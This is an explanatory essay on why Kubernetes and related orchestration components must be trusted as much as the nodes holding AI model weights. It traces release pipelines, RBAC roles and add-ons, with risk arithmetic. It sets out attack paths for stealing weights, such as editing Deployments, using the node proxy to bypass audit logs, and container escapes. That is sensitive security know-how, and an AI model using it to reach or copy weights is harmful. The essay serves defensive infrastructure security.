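# Why Orchestration Systems Must Be Trusted as Much as the Servers That Hold Model Weights

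## How a served model gets from source code to a GPU node

Orchestration systems are software for running programs across many computers. They assign each program to a machine, restart programs after a failure and replace old versions with new ones. AI developers use them to serve large models to the public. The best known is Kubernetes, an open-source project that *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes as a dominant orchestration layer for production workloads. Others include Slurm on research supercomputers, Ray for distributed Python programs and Borg inside Google.

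A language model is served by a program called a model server, which keeps the model's weights in memory and uses them to compute a reply to each request. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up hundreds of gibibytes on disk, according to NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading*. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without its developer, so the machines that hold them obviously need guarding. But those machines get their programs from elsewhere, and an engineer's edit passes through a good deal of other software before it becomes part of a running model server.

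A Kubernetes installation, or cluster, has a control plane and worker machines called nodes. Each node is a physical or virtual machine that contributes processors, memory and sometimes graphics processors (GPUs), the accelerators on which most large models run. A node with model weights in its memory is a weight node. Programs reach a node as container images, which package programs with the files they depend on. A container is a running copy of an image. The smallest unit that Kubernetes runs is a pod, a group of one or more containers placed together on one node.

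The control plane is the set of services that determine what runs on which node. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* notes that setup scripts typically start all of these services on one machine and keep users' containers off it. A model server and its weights would therefore normally be on different hardware from the control plane that placed the server.

### One release, step by step

Suppose an engineer fixes a bug in the model server and the developer wants the fix in production. The release usually takes eight steps, and only the last one transfers model weights.

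| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Do weight bytes pass through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | A proposed change | An approved change in the source repository | No |
| Build service | Approved source code, libraries, a base image | A container image and its digest (a fingerprint of the content) | Normally no |
| Container registry | The image | The same image, for any node that requests it with valid credentials | Normally no |
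| Release tool | A configuration file that names the image | A request to the control plane's API server | No |
| API server and controllers | The request | Records of new pods that have no node yet | No |
| Scheduler | Pod records, the state of the nodes | A node for each pod | No |
| Node agent (kubelet) and container runtime | A pod record, the image | A running process | Normally no |
| Start of the model server | A model's name and version, the files in storage | Weights in host and GPU memory | Yes |

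Engineers call the automated part of this path the deployment pipeline. It begins when a colleague approves the change and ends with the software running. After the approval, a build service fetches the source, compiles it, runs tests, packs the result into an image and uploads that image to a container registry, the server from which nodes download images.

An image in the registry can be identified by a tag or a digest. A tag is a label that people choose, such as a version number, and its owner can move it to a different image at any time. A digest is a cryptographic hash of the image's content, so any change to the content changes the digest. The Kubernetes documentation page *Images* recommends using a digest to make sure every pod runs the same code. If a reference contains both a tag and a digest, Kubernetes uses only the digest to download the image.

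The table includes the word "normally" because some teams pack the model files into an image as well. KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes, supports this. In the procedure that Red Hat's *Storing models* describes, the build copies a directory of model files into a small base image, and the user uploads the result to a registry. The weights then pass through the build machine and the container registry, so both need the same protection as a weight store.

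After the new image reaches the registry, the cluster is still running the old one. Many teams keep a repository that declares what should be running and use a release tool, commonly Argo CD, to make the cluster match. According to Argo CD's *Architectural Overview*, its application controller continuously compares the cluster's live state with the state declared in the repository and can correct any difference. AWS's default is to check the repository every six minutes, and customers can choose automatic correction or manual approval. The edit that deploys the bug fix may therefore be a single line of configuration, the one that names the image.

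The release tool sends that edit to the API server, the front end of the control plane. The API server stores all of the cluster's records in a database called etcd. One of these records, the Deployment, contains a template for pods (including the image they should run) and the number of copies wanted. A controller, one of the control plane's background processes, watches these records and acts on changes. Kubernetes' *Deployments* states that a rollout starts if and only if the pod template changes. The controller then starts pods from the new template while it retires the old ones, and by default it keeps the total between 75% and 125% of the number wanted. A service with four copies therefore has between three and five pods available or starting during the switch. Someone who changes the template in this record can make the control plane replace every running copy without anyone logging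 in to a node.

New pods have no node at first. The scheduler, another control plane service, finds these pods and chooses a node for each in two steps, which Kubernetes calls filtering and scoring. Filtering removes the nodes that cannot run the pod. For example, a pod that requests GPUs can run only on a node with enough free GPUs. Scoring ranks the remaining nodes, and the scheduler picks the one with the highest score, choosing at random if there is a tie. It then reports its choice to the API server, a step called binding. Users can also specify a node when they define a pod, although the documentation describes this as a special case.

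On the chosen node, an agent called the kubelet reads the pod's specification and directs the container runtime, the software that runs containers, to fetch the image and start it. If the registry is private, the pod's record or the node's configuration supplies the credentials. By default, the node downloads an image with an ordinary version tag only if it doesn't already have a copy. A setting can instead make the runtime contact the registry at every start, resolve the tag to a digest and download any missing parts.

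This default matters because each node decides separately whether to fetch an image. If someone moves a tag to a different image, the Deployment's template stays the same, so no rollout begins and nothing visible happens. But the next pod to start on a node without a stored copy will fetch the new content, while other pods keep running the old. The Kubernetes documentation warns about this mix of old and new code, which is the practical reason to use digests.

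### Loading the weights

A model server starts with its code but must then load the model's weights. Google Cloud's *Accelerate model downloads on GKE with NVIDIA Run:ai Model Streamer* describes a cold start in which the node pulls the image, the process starts, and the weights load into GPU memory, with the loading of weights taking the longest.

The choice of weights usually comes from a model registry, a catalogue that records model versions, where their files are stored and which version should be in service. Unlike a container registry, it generally holds no large files. For example, the *Model Registry* in Kubeflow, an open-source set of machine-learning tools for Kubernetes, stores only metadata, while the model files stay in Amazon's S3 or another object store. A program that queries the registry for a name and version gets back the address of the model files.

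Model registries have movable names too. MLflow, another widely used registry, numbers the versions of a model and lets users attach an alias such as "champion" to one of them. Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* likens aliases to the tags on container images, and they carry the same risk. Where servers look up their model by alias, moving the alias changes which version the next server to start will load. The code stays the same, so a reviewer who watches only code changes would miss the change.

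In a cluster that uses KServe, a helper called the storage initializer downloads the model files to a local directory that the model server can open. It runs in the same pod as the server, before the server starts, and can authenticate to the object store with a cloud service account or access keys. The *Model Registry Custom Storage Initializer* is a version for models listed in a registry. It reads the model's name and version from its configuration, queries the registry for the location of the files, and downloads them to a directory such as /mnt/models. The node exchanges a few lines of text with the registry and receives the hundreds of gigabytes of model files from the object store.

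The weights move from storage into the node's main memory and then into GPU memory. With cloud storage, NVIDIA notes, the loader often saves the files to the node's local disk first. NVIDIA's Model Streamer, an open-source loader, overlaps these stages. In NVIDIA's own tests with Llama 3 8B, a small model of 15 GB, a standard loader took about 48 seconds to move the weights from a solid-state drive to the GPU, and the streamer took about 14. From S3, the streamer took just under 5 seconds. Microsoft (2026) describes the same tool on its Azure cloud, where it skips the local disk and reads the weights through main memory straight into GPU memory. The motive is speed, since an idle GPU is expensive, but skipping the disk also means that the disk no longer holds a copy of the model files, though the copies in memory remain.

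### Where the weights are readable

Developers can encrypt model files in storage, and cloud object stores often do so by default. A thief who steals the disk or copies the encrypted data can't read the weights without the key. This protection ends when the server loads the model, because the GPU has to compute with the actual numbers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states that inference requires full access to the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but the paper judges it too immature for the scale and speed that inference demands.

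So the weights have to be decrypted somewhere on the node. On an ordinary machine, they are readable in main memory at least during the transfer, and then in GPU memory. Loading takes seconds or minutes, but as Asad and colleagues point out, model parameters stay in GPU memory for the lifetime of the process, so the weights are exposed for as long as the service runs.

Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* lists who can read data in this state: the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the layer that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and anyone with privileged access to the machine. Asad and colleagues add a Kubernetes administrator with credentials. Both companies sell products meant to close this gap, so they have some interest in emphasising it, but its existence is not in dispute. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* also separates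 measures for weights at rest from those for weights in use. For the latter, it recommends confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware encrypts against the host. It warns that these do not protect against flaws in the application or against authorised users with access to the node, and advises customers to restrict shell access and node-level debugging tightly.

The model server, or whatever program the node has started in its place, needs no special privilege to read the weights, because reading them is its job. The node did not choose that program. The build service produced the code, the container registry supplied it, and the control plane assigned it to the node because of a line in a configuration file. Even the model registry has a small part in the choice. Kubeflow's *Architecture* calls its registry a passive store of metadata, "not meant to be a Control Plane", but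 the registry stores the model's format, which KServe uses to select the serving software. Most systems on the release path never read the weights, but each helps decide which program will, and it is debatable whether that influence amounts to access.

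## Why choosing the code on a node amounts to access to the weights

The case for counting that influence as access has three steps.

1. A process on a weight node can read the weights if it has enough privilege. The model server's own rights suffice, and on an ordinary machine so do an administrator's.
2. A component that can start such a process can read the weights by proxy, because it can make the node run a program that copies them.
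3. Anyone who controls that component has the same power, and so does anyone who controls the controller, however long the chain.

The API server is an example of step 2. It stores no model files, but an attacker who can edit its records can replace the model server with another program, which then starts with the old one's GPUs and storage credentials. This is less convenient than logging in to the node, because the attacker has to prepare the program in advance, the change leaves a record, and the attacker still has to get the copied weights out of the network. None of these obstacles exists because the API server holds no weights.

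### The trusted computing base

Designers of military computers faced the same problem inside a single machine in the 1970s. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979) defined a trusted computing base as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. These had to check every access to data, protect themselves from interference and be simple enough to verify. To help protect them, processors ran software in domains with different levels of privilege. Nibaldi warned that if untrusted software also ran in the privileged domain, it could subvert the controls and make the separation useless. An orchestration system with the right to start privileged programs can put untrusted software in that domain on every machine it manages.

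The access control mechanisms turned out to include programs as ordinary as the print spooler, which queues documents for a printer. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, explained that a spooler on a military system had to read files of every classification and delete them after printing. The deletion broke the rules that the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforced, so designers exempted the spooler from those rules. Rushby called the kernel and all such exempt programs the trusted computing base, and argued that designers had to verify all of it, showing that no exempt program abused its privileges and that no other program could usurp them. Clusters have similar programs, such as the monitoring and driver software that runs with wide privileges on every node.

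Wagner's university lecture notes, *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, define the base more broadly, without reference to operating systems, as the portion of a system that must operate correctly for the security goals to hold. Anything outside it can misbehave, even maliciously, without defeating those goals. "Trusted" here means that a component could break the system's security, not that it deserves to be relied on, which is what "trustworthy" means.

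Wagner's example is a machine that only authorised people should be able to log in to remotely. The login program is in the trusted computing base because it checks who they are. The processor is also in the base, as is the operating system, which could tamper with the login program's memory. A web browser on the same machine is outside the base if the operating system isolates it. Applying the same test to the goal of protecting the weights gives the weight trust boundary, which runs through several machines because the programs on a weight node come from other machines.

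Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* gives administrators a version of the rule called the clean source principle, which requires "all security dependencies to be as trustworthy as the object being secured". A dependency is anything that controls the object, so an adversary who controls a dependency also controls the object. Microsoft adds that most enterprises have many thousands of these control relationships, which form chains and sometimes loops. SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) argues that every weak dependency creates an attack path, however strong any single platform looks. SpecterOps promotes a tool for mapping such paths, so it has a reason to stress them, but the point follows from the principle.

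*Security architecture anti-patterns*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2019, uses the term "browse-up" for administering a system from a device that is less trusted than the system. Many organisations try to fix this with a jump box, an intermediate server through which administrators must connect. The NCSC considers it a misconception that this solves the problem. A jump box helps with monitoring, but malware on the administrator's device can still hijack the session after a genuine two-factor login. The NCSC's remedy is to "browse down", which means administering the system from a clean device and using email and the web in a separate environment that has no administrative access.

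The same guidance describes the mistake of building layered defences around ordinary network traffic while leaving an easier route to an organisation's most valuable data through the management network. A model developer could make the same mistake by putting firewalls, rate limits and abuse monitoring in front of a model's public interface while letting a single administrator's account on the control plane replace the model server.

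### The boundary as a graph

Both rules describe a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Let each component be a point, and draw an arrow (an edge) from A to B if A can decide what runs on B. Where B issues instructions, as a system for approving code does, the edge means that A can make B issue the instruction A wants. If *W* is the set of weight nodes, then

weight trust boundary = *W* plus every component from which a path of edges leads to a member of *W*.

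The boundary includes the weight nodes, every component with an edge into them, every component with an edge into those, and so on until there is nothing new to add. A dashboard that only receives measurements from the nodes has no edge into them, so it stays outside. The program on each node that sends the measurements is inside, and so is the system that updates it.

The graph shows what would be sufficient for an attack, but not how much effort the attack would take or how likely it is. A component five edges from a weight node is as much inside as one next to it, although an attacker who starts from the more distant component has more steps to complete and more chances to be noticed.

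A simple edge also can't represent a two-person rule. If Alice and Bob can each release code alone, each has an edge to the release system, and an attacker needs to compromise only one of them. If the system requires both approvals, they share one joint edge, because they can decide what runs only together. Neither is then inside the boundary individually. The software that enforces the rule is still inside, as is any administrator who can turn the rule off.

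Requiring approval from two people can greatly reduce risk, but it provides little protection if one system can issue both approvals. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over Alice's account in a year and an independent 1% chance of taking over Bob's. The chance of taking over both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Now suppose both accounts depend on one sign-on service, which also has a 1% chance of compromise. Whoever controls that service can act as both Alice and Bob, so the total chance rises to about 1.01%, about a hundred times as high.

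### Eight components at 1% each

In this example, a developer's release path includes the eight components below. The nodes run whatever the control plane sends them, the developer refers to images by tag, and nobody checks signatures. The privileged add-on is a helper, perhaps for networking or monitoring, with administrator-level rights on each node. The deployment controller creates new pods when the configuration changes.

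| Component | What it can decide about a weight node | Harm if an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Source approvals | Which source code enters the build | Theft, tampering, outage |
| Build service | What the finished image contains | Theft, tampering, outage |
| Container registry | Which image the node receives for a tag | Theft, tampering, outage |
| Model registry | Which model files the server loads | Tampering, outage; theft if an entry can also select code |
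| Deployment controller | Which image new pods use | Theft, tampering, outage |
| API server | All the records of what should run | Theft, tampering, outage |
| Privileged node add-on | What its own process does on the node | Theft, tampering, outage |
| Node runtime | Which program actually starts | Theft, tampering, outage |

Suppose that each has a 1% chance of compromise in a year and that the eight events are independent. The 1% is an assumption to make the arithmetic easy and has no measurement behind it. The chance that all eight survive the year is 0.99 multiplied by itself eight times, so the chance that at least one falls is

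1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%.

A developer who guards only the node runtime and puts the yearly risk at 1% therefore underestimates it by a factor of nearly eight. Over five years, the risk is about 33%. Protecting one of the eight components perfectly would reduce the yearly risk only to 6.8%. To bring the total down to 1%, each component would need a yearly risk of about 0.13%, or one in 800.

The clean source principle is easier to see when components carry unequal risks. If seven components each have a 0.1% chance of being compromised and an eighth has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 10.6%, nearly all of it from the eighth. Further work on the other seven would barely reduce the total.

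The 7.7% figure assumes that the eight systems are compromised independently. Shared causes, such as one administrator account that opens all eight, make compromises coincide, which lowers the chance that *at least one* system is compromised. If all eight were always compromised together, that chance would be just 1%. If no two were ever compromised in the same year, it would be 8%, the highest possible figure, so 7.7% is close to the worst case for components of this quality. Shared causes have the opposite effect on a two-person rule, because they raise the chance that *both* people are compromised. Assuming independence can therefore overstate the danger where one failure is enough, here by a factor of up to nearly eight, and badly understate it where an attacker needs two.

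It also treats attacks as random events that don't respond to defenses. Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* advises defenders to assume that attackers pursue an outcome, combine small weaknesses and switch to the easiest available path when something blocks them. Improving one component may therefore lead attackers to target the other seven more. The list of eight may also be incomplete. A sign-on service that controls access to all of them is a ninth component, even if nobody thinks of it as part of the release path.

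The last column of the table matters because a trusted computing base is defined for a particular security goal. Nibaldi separated disclosure of information, destructive modification and denial of service, which for model weights are theft, tampering and outage. A component may need to be trusted to prevent one of these and be irrelevant to another. The model registry is the clearest example. Someone who controls it can switch a service to an old or altered model. But if its entries can never affect which code runs, that person can't use it to steal the weights, and the baseline for theft falls to seven components and 6.8%.

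The choice of goal also explains why security documents can disagree about what belongs in the trusted computing base. RAND (2024), a study by the US research organisation of how to protect weights, covers only theft, copying and mimicry, and leaves the model's integrity and availability to others. The C8s design puts the Kubernetes control plane outside the trusted computing base for secrecy and integrity, but Asad and colleagues concede that a compromised control plane could still refuse to schedule workloads or shut down virtual machines, so it must still be trusted for availability.

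### Does this put every engineer's laptop inside?

Taken literally, the rule looks absurd because it extends to the laptops where engineers write the code, and to the browsers, chat programs and software from dozens of suppliers that run on those laptops. A boundary that wide no longer helps a security team decide where to spend its time. With 200 engineers and the same 1% assumption, the chance that an attacker controls at least one laptop during a year is 87%.

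The guidance mostly accepts this logic and calls for more secure devices for administrators. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* says that a session is never more secure than the device on which it begins, even when it passes through a jump server. Microsoft allows one exception to the clean source principle, for personal and partners' devices used for ordinary business, where the assets are of relatively low value. It does not allow the exception for privileged access, and it openly disagrees with vendors who believe their products can make up for a weaker device. ETSI's *Privileged Access Workstations* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body, also rejects standard corporate devices for privileged work, even hardened ones. It allows an administrator's workstation to be managed only from another privileged access workstation.

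The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sorts privileged roles by the damage a compromise would do, and its *Privileged Users Security Policy* requires dedicated workstations only for the top two tiers. This is a sensible way to keep the cost down, but the lowest tier includes password resets because DWP considers their impact limited. A help desk that can reset a cluster administrator's password has a path to the weight nodes, so the lowest tier is safe only if its members cannot gain access to such accounts.

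An engineer who can propose a change but can't release it alone has no edge to the release system, so the engineer's laptop is outside the boundary as long as the approval is genuine. Microsoft's *Zero Trust for source code access* describes one way to ensure this. The scheme requires proof of a person's presence for production repositories and relies on hardware tokens and secure workstations. Automated accounts need exemptions, which Microsoft lists as a drawback because someone has to keep monitoring them.

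A two-person rule is a weak defence against stolen accounts if anyone in the company can approve code, but a fairly strong one if only a few people on dedicated machines can. If any two of the 200 engineers can release code, the chance that an attacker controls at least two of their laptops in the same year is still about 60%. With ten approvers it is 0.4%. Both figures are rough, because they assume independence and ignore the need for the two compromises to overlap in time.

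The objection is therefore a valid criticism of a cluster in which any engineer can change production alone, because the engineers' laptops really are inside the trust boundary there. It isn't a good argument against the rule, because the developer can remove most of the edges, though some will remain. Microsoft notes that the principle can extend to a rigorous review of every component in the supply chain, including installation media. It ranks this below its other controls and considers it appropriate for organisations that face highly sophisticated attackers, which presumably include a developer trying to keep its weights from the most capable states.

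### Where the argument fails

The power to choose code stops amounting to access under any of three conditions.

**The node can refuse the code.** This breaks step 2. In the C8s design, software on each node compares every container image's digest with a signed list of permitted images. The control plane can request any image, but the node rejects those not on the list. For theft and tampering, this removes the edge from the API server to the weight node, provided that an approved image can't be turned to other uses through its settings. It also adds an edge from whoever signs the list. The change is worthwhile because the signing system is smaller and easier to guard than the control plane, but the developer still has to trust whoever signs the list.

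**The code cannot reach the weights.** The attacker's program runs, but step 1 fails because the program lacks the access it needs. It may be running on a machine without weights, or outside the confidential virtual machine that holds them. In C8s, a key service releases the keys for the model files only to software that has passed attestation, and it keeps the keys out of any place the control plane can read. RAND instead suggests interfaces designed to resist copying, reasoning that most uses of the weights don't require flexible read access to all of them. Both approaches depend on the isolation working. Asad and colleagues say the threats their design doesn't stop include side channels (leaks through timing or memory-access patterns), physical attacks and bugs in the approved program.

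A program that has read the weights must still send them somewhere to steal them, so a defender can restrict what leaves the server. Rushby describes an early version of this defence, in a device that encrypted messages between a computer and a network. The software that handled unencrypted data was too large to verify, and it needed a small unencrypted channel for message headers. The design put a simple "censor" on that channel to check the form of each message, which reduced the scope for smuggling data out to an acceptable level. The complicated software no longer had to be correct, as long as the censor was. This approach suits model weights because RAND expects their large size to make copying easier to monitor or prevent. An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave, also relies on their size. However, it only protects against theft. An attacker whose program is running beside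 the weights can still alter the model's answers, shut the service down or use the model where it is.

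## The Kubernetes API server, scheduler and node agents

In the eight-component example, the API server, the deployment controller and the privileged add-on had the same power over a weight node. A real control plane has more parts, and Kubernetes doesn't give them all the same permissions. With role-based access control (RBAC), each part connects to the API server under its own name, and a role lists what that name is allowed to do, such as read or delete pods. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, roles can only add permissions, since there are no "deny" rules.

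The roles make it possible to work out what an attacker would gain from each part alone, before breaking into anything else.

| Part | What control of it gives | Is that enough to steal the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| API server | Any change to any record; commands inside any container | Yes |
| etcd | Any change to any record, without the API server's checks | Yes |
| Controller manager | All stored credentials; a login as any program in the cluster | Yes |
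| Scheduler | The choice of node for waiting pods; deletion of pods | Not without a second foothold |
| Kubelet on a weight node | That machine | Yes |
| Kubelet on another node | That machine and the credentials of its pods | No, if two restrictions are in force |

### The API server, etcd and the controllers

No role limits the API server, because it is the program that enforces the roles. An attacker who controls it can replace the model server by editing the model server's Deployment or, more quietly, run a command inside the existing model server, which leaves the Deployment unchanged. The attacker can run that command because the kubelets accept the API server's certificate. According to Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization*, operators must authorise that certificate for every action on the kubelet's general-purpose interface, including running commands in any container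 on the node.

The API server checks each request before writing the result to etcd. Someone who can write to etcd directly bypasses these checks, and the controllers, scheduler and kubelets then act on the forged record as they would on any other.

Read access to etcd is dangerous too. Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in records called Secrets, and Kaiser (2026), an NVIDIA engineer, points out in the talk *If it's shared, it's vulnerable* that etcd has no isolation between rows. If the credentials for the object store are among the Secrets, a thief who can read them may be able to download the weights without accessing a weight node. Google Cloud recommends keeping all such keys outside the cluster and giving workloads short-lived credentials instead. This removes the stored copy but doesn't stop someone who can start a pod under the model server's identity, because the cloud will issue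 that pod the same short-lived credentials.

The controllers normally run together in one process, the controller manager. Kubernetes can give each controller its own account, so that a bug in one doesn't expose the permissions of the others. Otherwise, they all share one credential that carries every controller's role. Separate accounts help less if an attacker controls the whole process. *func ClusterRoles()*, the code that defines the default roles, gives the controller manager itself permission to read every Secret and to issue tokens for service accounts, the identities that programs use inside a cluster. With those tokens, an attacker can log in as the deployment controller or any other program that has a service account.

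### What the scheduler can do with its own credentials

The scheduler's role in the same code is much narrower. It lets the scheduler read pods, nodes and storage records, update pod status, delete pods, and create the bindings that assign waiting pods to nodes. It doesn't let the scheduler create a pod, change the image in a pod's record or read a Secret. That code is from an older release, and the current documentation describes the role only as access to the resources the scheduler requires, so operators should check the role on their own cluster. Removing default permissions from the role has no lasting effect by default, because the API server restores them each time it starts.

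The scheduler's credentials therefore let an attacker choose where pods run, but not what code they run. The attacker can also delete pods, which is enough to cause an outage. Stealing model weights requires more than this, but control over placement can supply the missing step in an attack already under way.

An attacker who controls the scheduler and has broken into a minor service elsewhere in the cluster can place the next copy of that service on a weight node. A rule that reserves the node for the model server is of little use, because the scheduler normally applies such rules. Once the copy is running there, only the isolation between containers protects the weights.

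Kaiser counts 39 named attacks since 2023 on resources that tenants of one machine share, such as the cache, the memory bus and the hypervisor, though the figures on a later slide add up to 37. Three of them are container escapes through the Linux kernel, which can give the attacker control of the machine and access to the weights. Many of the others leak information. In TDXRay (2026), an attacker on the same processor watched which parts of the shared cache a language model's tokenizer used and reconstructed a user's prompt word for word, even though the victim was running in an encrypted virtual machine. But a prompt is short, and copying hundreds of gigabytes through such a channel would be much harder, so container escapes are the greater worry for weight theft.

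A kubelet can read the Secrets of the pods assigned to its node. If an attacker already controls an ordinary node, a compromised scheduler can therefore expose the model server's credentials by assigning a new copy of the model server to that node. In the graph, the scheduler and the compromised node share a joint edge.

The machine the scheduler runs on matters more than the permissions its role grants. The control plane's services usually share a machine, so an attacker who gets from the scheduler's process to the host's operating system will find the API server's keys there, and often etcd's data as well. The role's narrow permissions help only if the attacker has stolen just the scheduler's credentials, or if the scheduler has its own machine.

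It also applies only to the standard scheduler. Kubernetes' *Scheduling, Preemption and Eviction* notes that operators can write and use their own. A team that does so, perhaps to place the parts of a large job close together, has to decide what permissions to give its scheduler. Overly broad permissions would give it a direct path to the weights that it would otherwise lack.

### The kubelet on a weight node and on other nodes

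The kubelet on a weight node starts and stops the containers there, so whoever controls it can read the weights. It also accepts requests over the network. By default, it treats a request without credentials as anonymous instead of rejecting it, and it allows every request. Installation tools commonly override both settings, but a developer who builds nodes by hand has to change them too, or anyone who can reach the kubelet's port can run commands in the model server. The recommended setup is for the kubelet to check with the API server whether each request is permitted, so this decision also depends on the API server.

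A large cluster may have hundreds of nodes that never hold weights, and these tend to run less carefully guarded software. If a kubelet on any of them could reach the weight nodes through the API server, all of them would be inside the trust boundary for the weights. Kubernetes has two features meant to prevent this.

The Node authorizer controls which requests a kubelet may make to the API server. According to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, a kubelet can read only its own node's record, the pods assigned to that node, and the Secrets and volumes those pods use. The limit on reading other nodes and pods became a stable feature only in version 1.34. The authorizer also lets kubelets modify nodes and the status of pods, but the NodeRestriction admission plugin limits those changes to the kubelet's own node and pods.

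Both features identify a kubelet by its name and group. If a deployment puts its kubelets in a different group, or gives them credentials that don't identify individual nodes, neither feature applies to them. Those kubelets then have whatever permissions they were granted earlier. An old role that Kubernetes keeps for clusters created before version 1.8 gives its holder read access to all Secrets.

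### Why labels and taints don't reserve a node

Operators usually separate weight nodes from the rest with labels and taints. A label is a tag on a node's record, and a pod can ask to run only on nodes with a given label. A taint repels pods unless their records contain a matching toleration.

Labels keep the model server on the right machines only if other machines can't acquire those labels. If a compromised node could label itself as a weight node, the scheduler could send it the model server and its credentials. *KEP-279*, the design proposal behind Kubernetes' current rule, reserves the prefix node-restriction.kubernetes.io/ for labels that kubelets can't set on their own nodes. The rule restricts only Kubernetes' own families of labels, so a kubelet could still set a label that the developer invented without the reserved prefix. Even within those families, kubelets can set several labels,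 including the one for machine type. Selecting nodes by that label is a natural way to place a model server on GPU machines, but it relies on every node to report its own type truthfully.

Another proposal, Kubernetes' *KEP-1314*, addresses a related attack, in which a compromised node reports pods with misleading labels so that a more privileged controller takes actions that help the attacker. Under the proposal, administrators would list the labels that pods reported by nodes may carry.

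Taints have a simpler weakness because whoever writes a pod's record also sets its tolerations and so decides whether a taint applies. Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations* also describes a way to bypass the scheduler. If a pod's record names a node, the pod goes to that node even if a taint forbids new pods there. A stricter type of taint makes the kubelet eject such a pod, but only if the pod doesn't tolerate the taint.

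Some clusters keep ordinary work off expensive GPU nodes by tainting them and using an admission plugin to add a toleration to every pod that requests a GPU. This saves the GPUs for jobs that need them, but anyone can get a pod onto these nodes by requesting a GPU. Labels and taints work only if the scheduler follows them and users don't try to get around them. Keeping an attacker off a node requires checking who submitted the pod, either through admission control or on the node itself.

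### Permissions that amount to control of a node

People and add-on programs have roles too, and some permissions that sound routine give the holder as much control as an administrator's login on a weight node. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists most of the permissions in the table below. A namespace is a named compartment for a cluster's records, and each team often has its own.

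| Permission | What it allows | When it exposes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Create pods or Deployments in a namespace | Run any image with that namespace's Secrets, volumes and service accounts | The model server is in the namespace |
| Create privileged pods | Take over the node the pod runs on | The pod can reach a weight node |
| Run commands in existing pods | Act as the program in the container | The program is the model server |
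| Use the node proxy, even with "get" only | Run commands in any container on the node | The node holds weights |
| Create persistent volumes | Open the node's own file system from a pod | Model files or credentials are on the node's disk |
| Change admission webhooks | Read new records and, with some webhooks, alter them | The webhook handles the model server's pods |
| Issue tokens or client certificates | Log in as another account | That account has one of the permissions above |
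| "Escalate", "bind" or "impersonate" | Gain permissions one was never given | Always, if the grant covers the whole cluster |

Pod creation is the permission developers are most likely to grant without noticing. Kubernetes has a standard "edit" role for people who work within a namespace. It doesn't let them change anyone's permissions, but it lets them run pods as any service account in the namespace and read its Secrets. In the older code, it also lets them run commands in existing pods. An engineer with "edit" in the model server's namespace can therefore access the weights, whatever their job title. The read-only "view" role excludes Secrets because their credentials would let a reader act as a service account.

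The Kubernetes documentation recommends treating boundaries within a namespace as weak and using separate namespaces for different levels of trust. It also recommends enforcing one of the two stricter pod security standards wherever users aren't fully trusted, to stop privileged pods from taking over nodes. Enforcing this standard protects a node that holds model weights from pods in other namespaces. It helps much less in the model server's own namespace, where an ordinary pod with the server's credentials can download the model files without special privileges. Anyone who can edit a namespace's labels may also be able to switch it to a looser standard.

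The node proxy permission passes requests through to the kubelet. Its "get" version lets the holder run commands in any container on the node, even though the name suggests read-only access. This is because some of the kubelet's commands use WebSocket, a protocol whose connections begin with a "get" request. These requests change no records and bypass both audit logging and admission control, so a team could miss them even if it had locked down every other route.

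Monitoring programs are the most likely to have the full proxy permission, because they collect information from every kubelet. Kubernetes has long had separate permissions for reading a kubelet's measurements, but a program that wanted the list of running pods used to need the full proxy permission. Kubernetes has since added separate permissions for that list and for the kubelet's health and configuration, which became stable in version 1.36. Upgrading doesn't remove the full proxy permission from programs that already have it, so operators still have to find and replace those grants.

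The API server can call outside programs, through admission webhooks, before it accepts a request. A validating webhook checks the new record and approves or rejects it. A mutating webhook can also change the record, for example by substituting a different image after a reviewer has approved the original. The programs that answer these calls are therefore a sensitive part of the control plane, even when they come from a third party and run in an ordinary pod.

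A 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-1974, shows how this can go wrong without any misuse of permissions. It affected ingress-nginx, an add-on that routes web traffic to services inside a cluster and has an admission controller that checks new routing rules. An attacker with access to the cluster's internal network could run code in that controller without logging in. In a default installation, the controller could read Secrets across the whole cluster. Control of any pod, however unimportant, could have been enough to start the attack, and is much easier to gain than control of an administrator's account. The Kubernetes project fixed the flaw in ingress-nginx versions 1.11.5 and 1.12.1.

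Kubernetes normally stops users from granting permissions they don't have. For example, someone who can't read Secrets can't create a role that allows it. The "escalate" and "bind" permissions remove this limit, and "impersonate" lets a user act as someone else. A user who can both request and approve client certificates can obtain one in any name, including that of a Kubernetes system component.

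Membership of the system:masters group grants even more power. Members bypass RBAC entirely, so removing their roles has no effect on their access. The Kubernetes project recommends against adding anyone to the group. In a cluster that serves valuable weights, a certificate for this group in effect gives its holder access to the weights, so the developer should guard it as carefully as the weights themselves.

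### Add-ons that run on every node

Most clusters have add-ons that need a copy on each node, such as GPU support, networking and monitoring. Kubernetes starts these copies from a record called a DaemonSet. A DaemonSet can include any tolerations, so the taint that keeps other pods off a weight node often doesn't keep these add-on pods off.

GPU support is the hardest to avoid. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* describes how, when a GPU pod starts, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives the container direct access to the GPU's device files and makes the host's driver libraries available inside it. The program in the container can then send hundreds of different commands, mostly undocumented, to driver code that runs in the host's kernel with the highest privilege. A bug in that code could expose every container on the node and the memory of every GPU. Edera sells a product that moves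 the driver out of the host's kernel, and it overstates the case in places. For example, it claims that the driver modules are on every node in the cluster, which is untrue where operators install them only on GPU machines. This doesn't change the risk for nodes that hold model weights, because they all need the driver.

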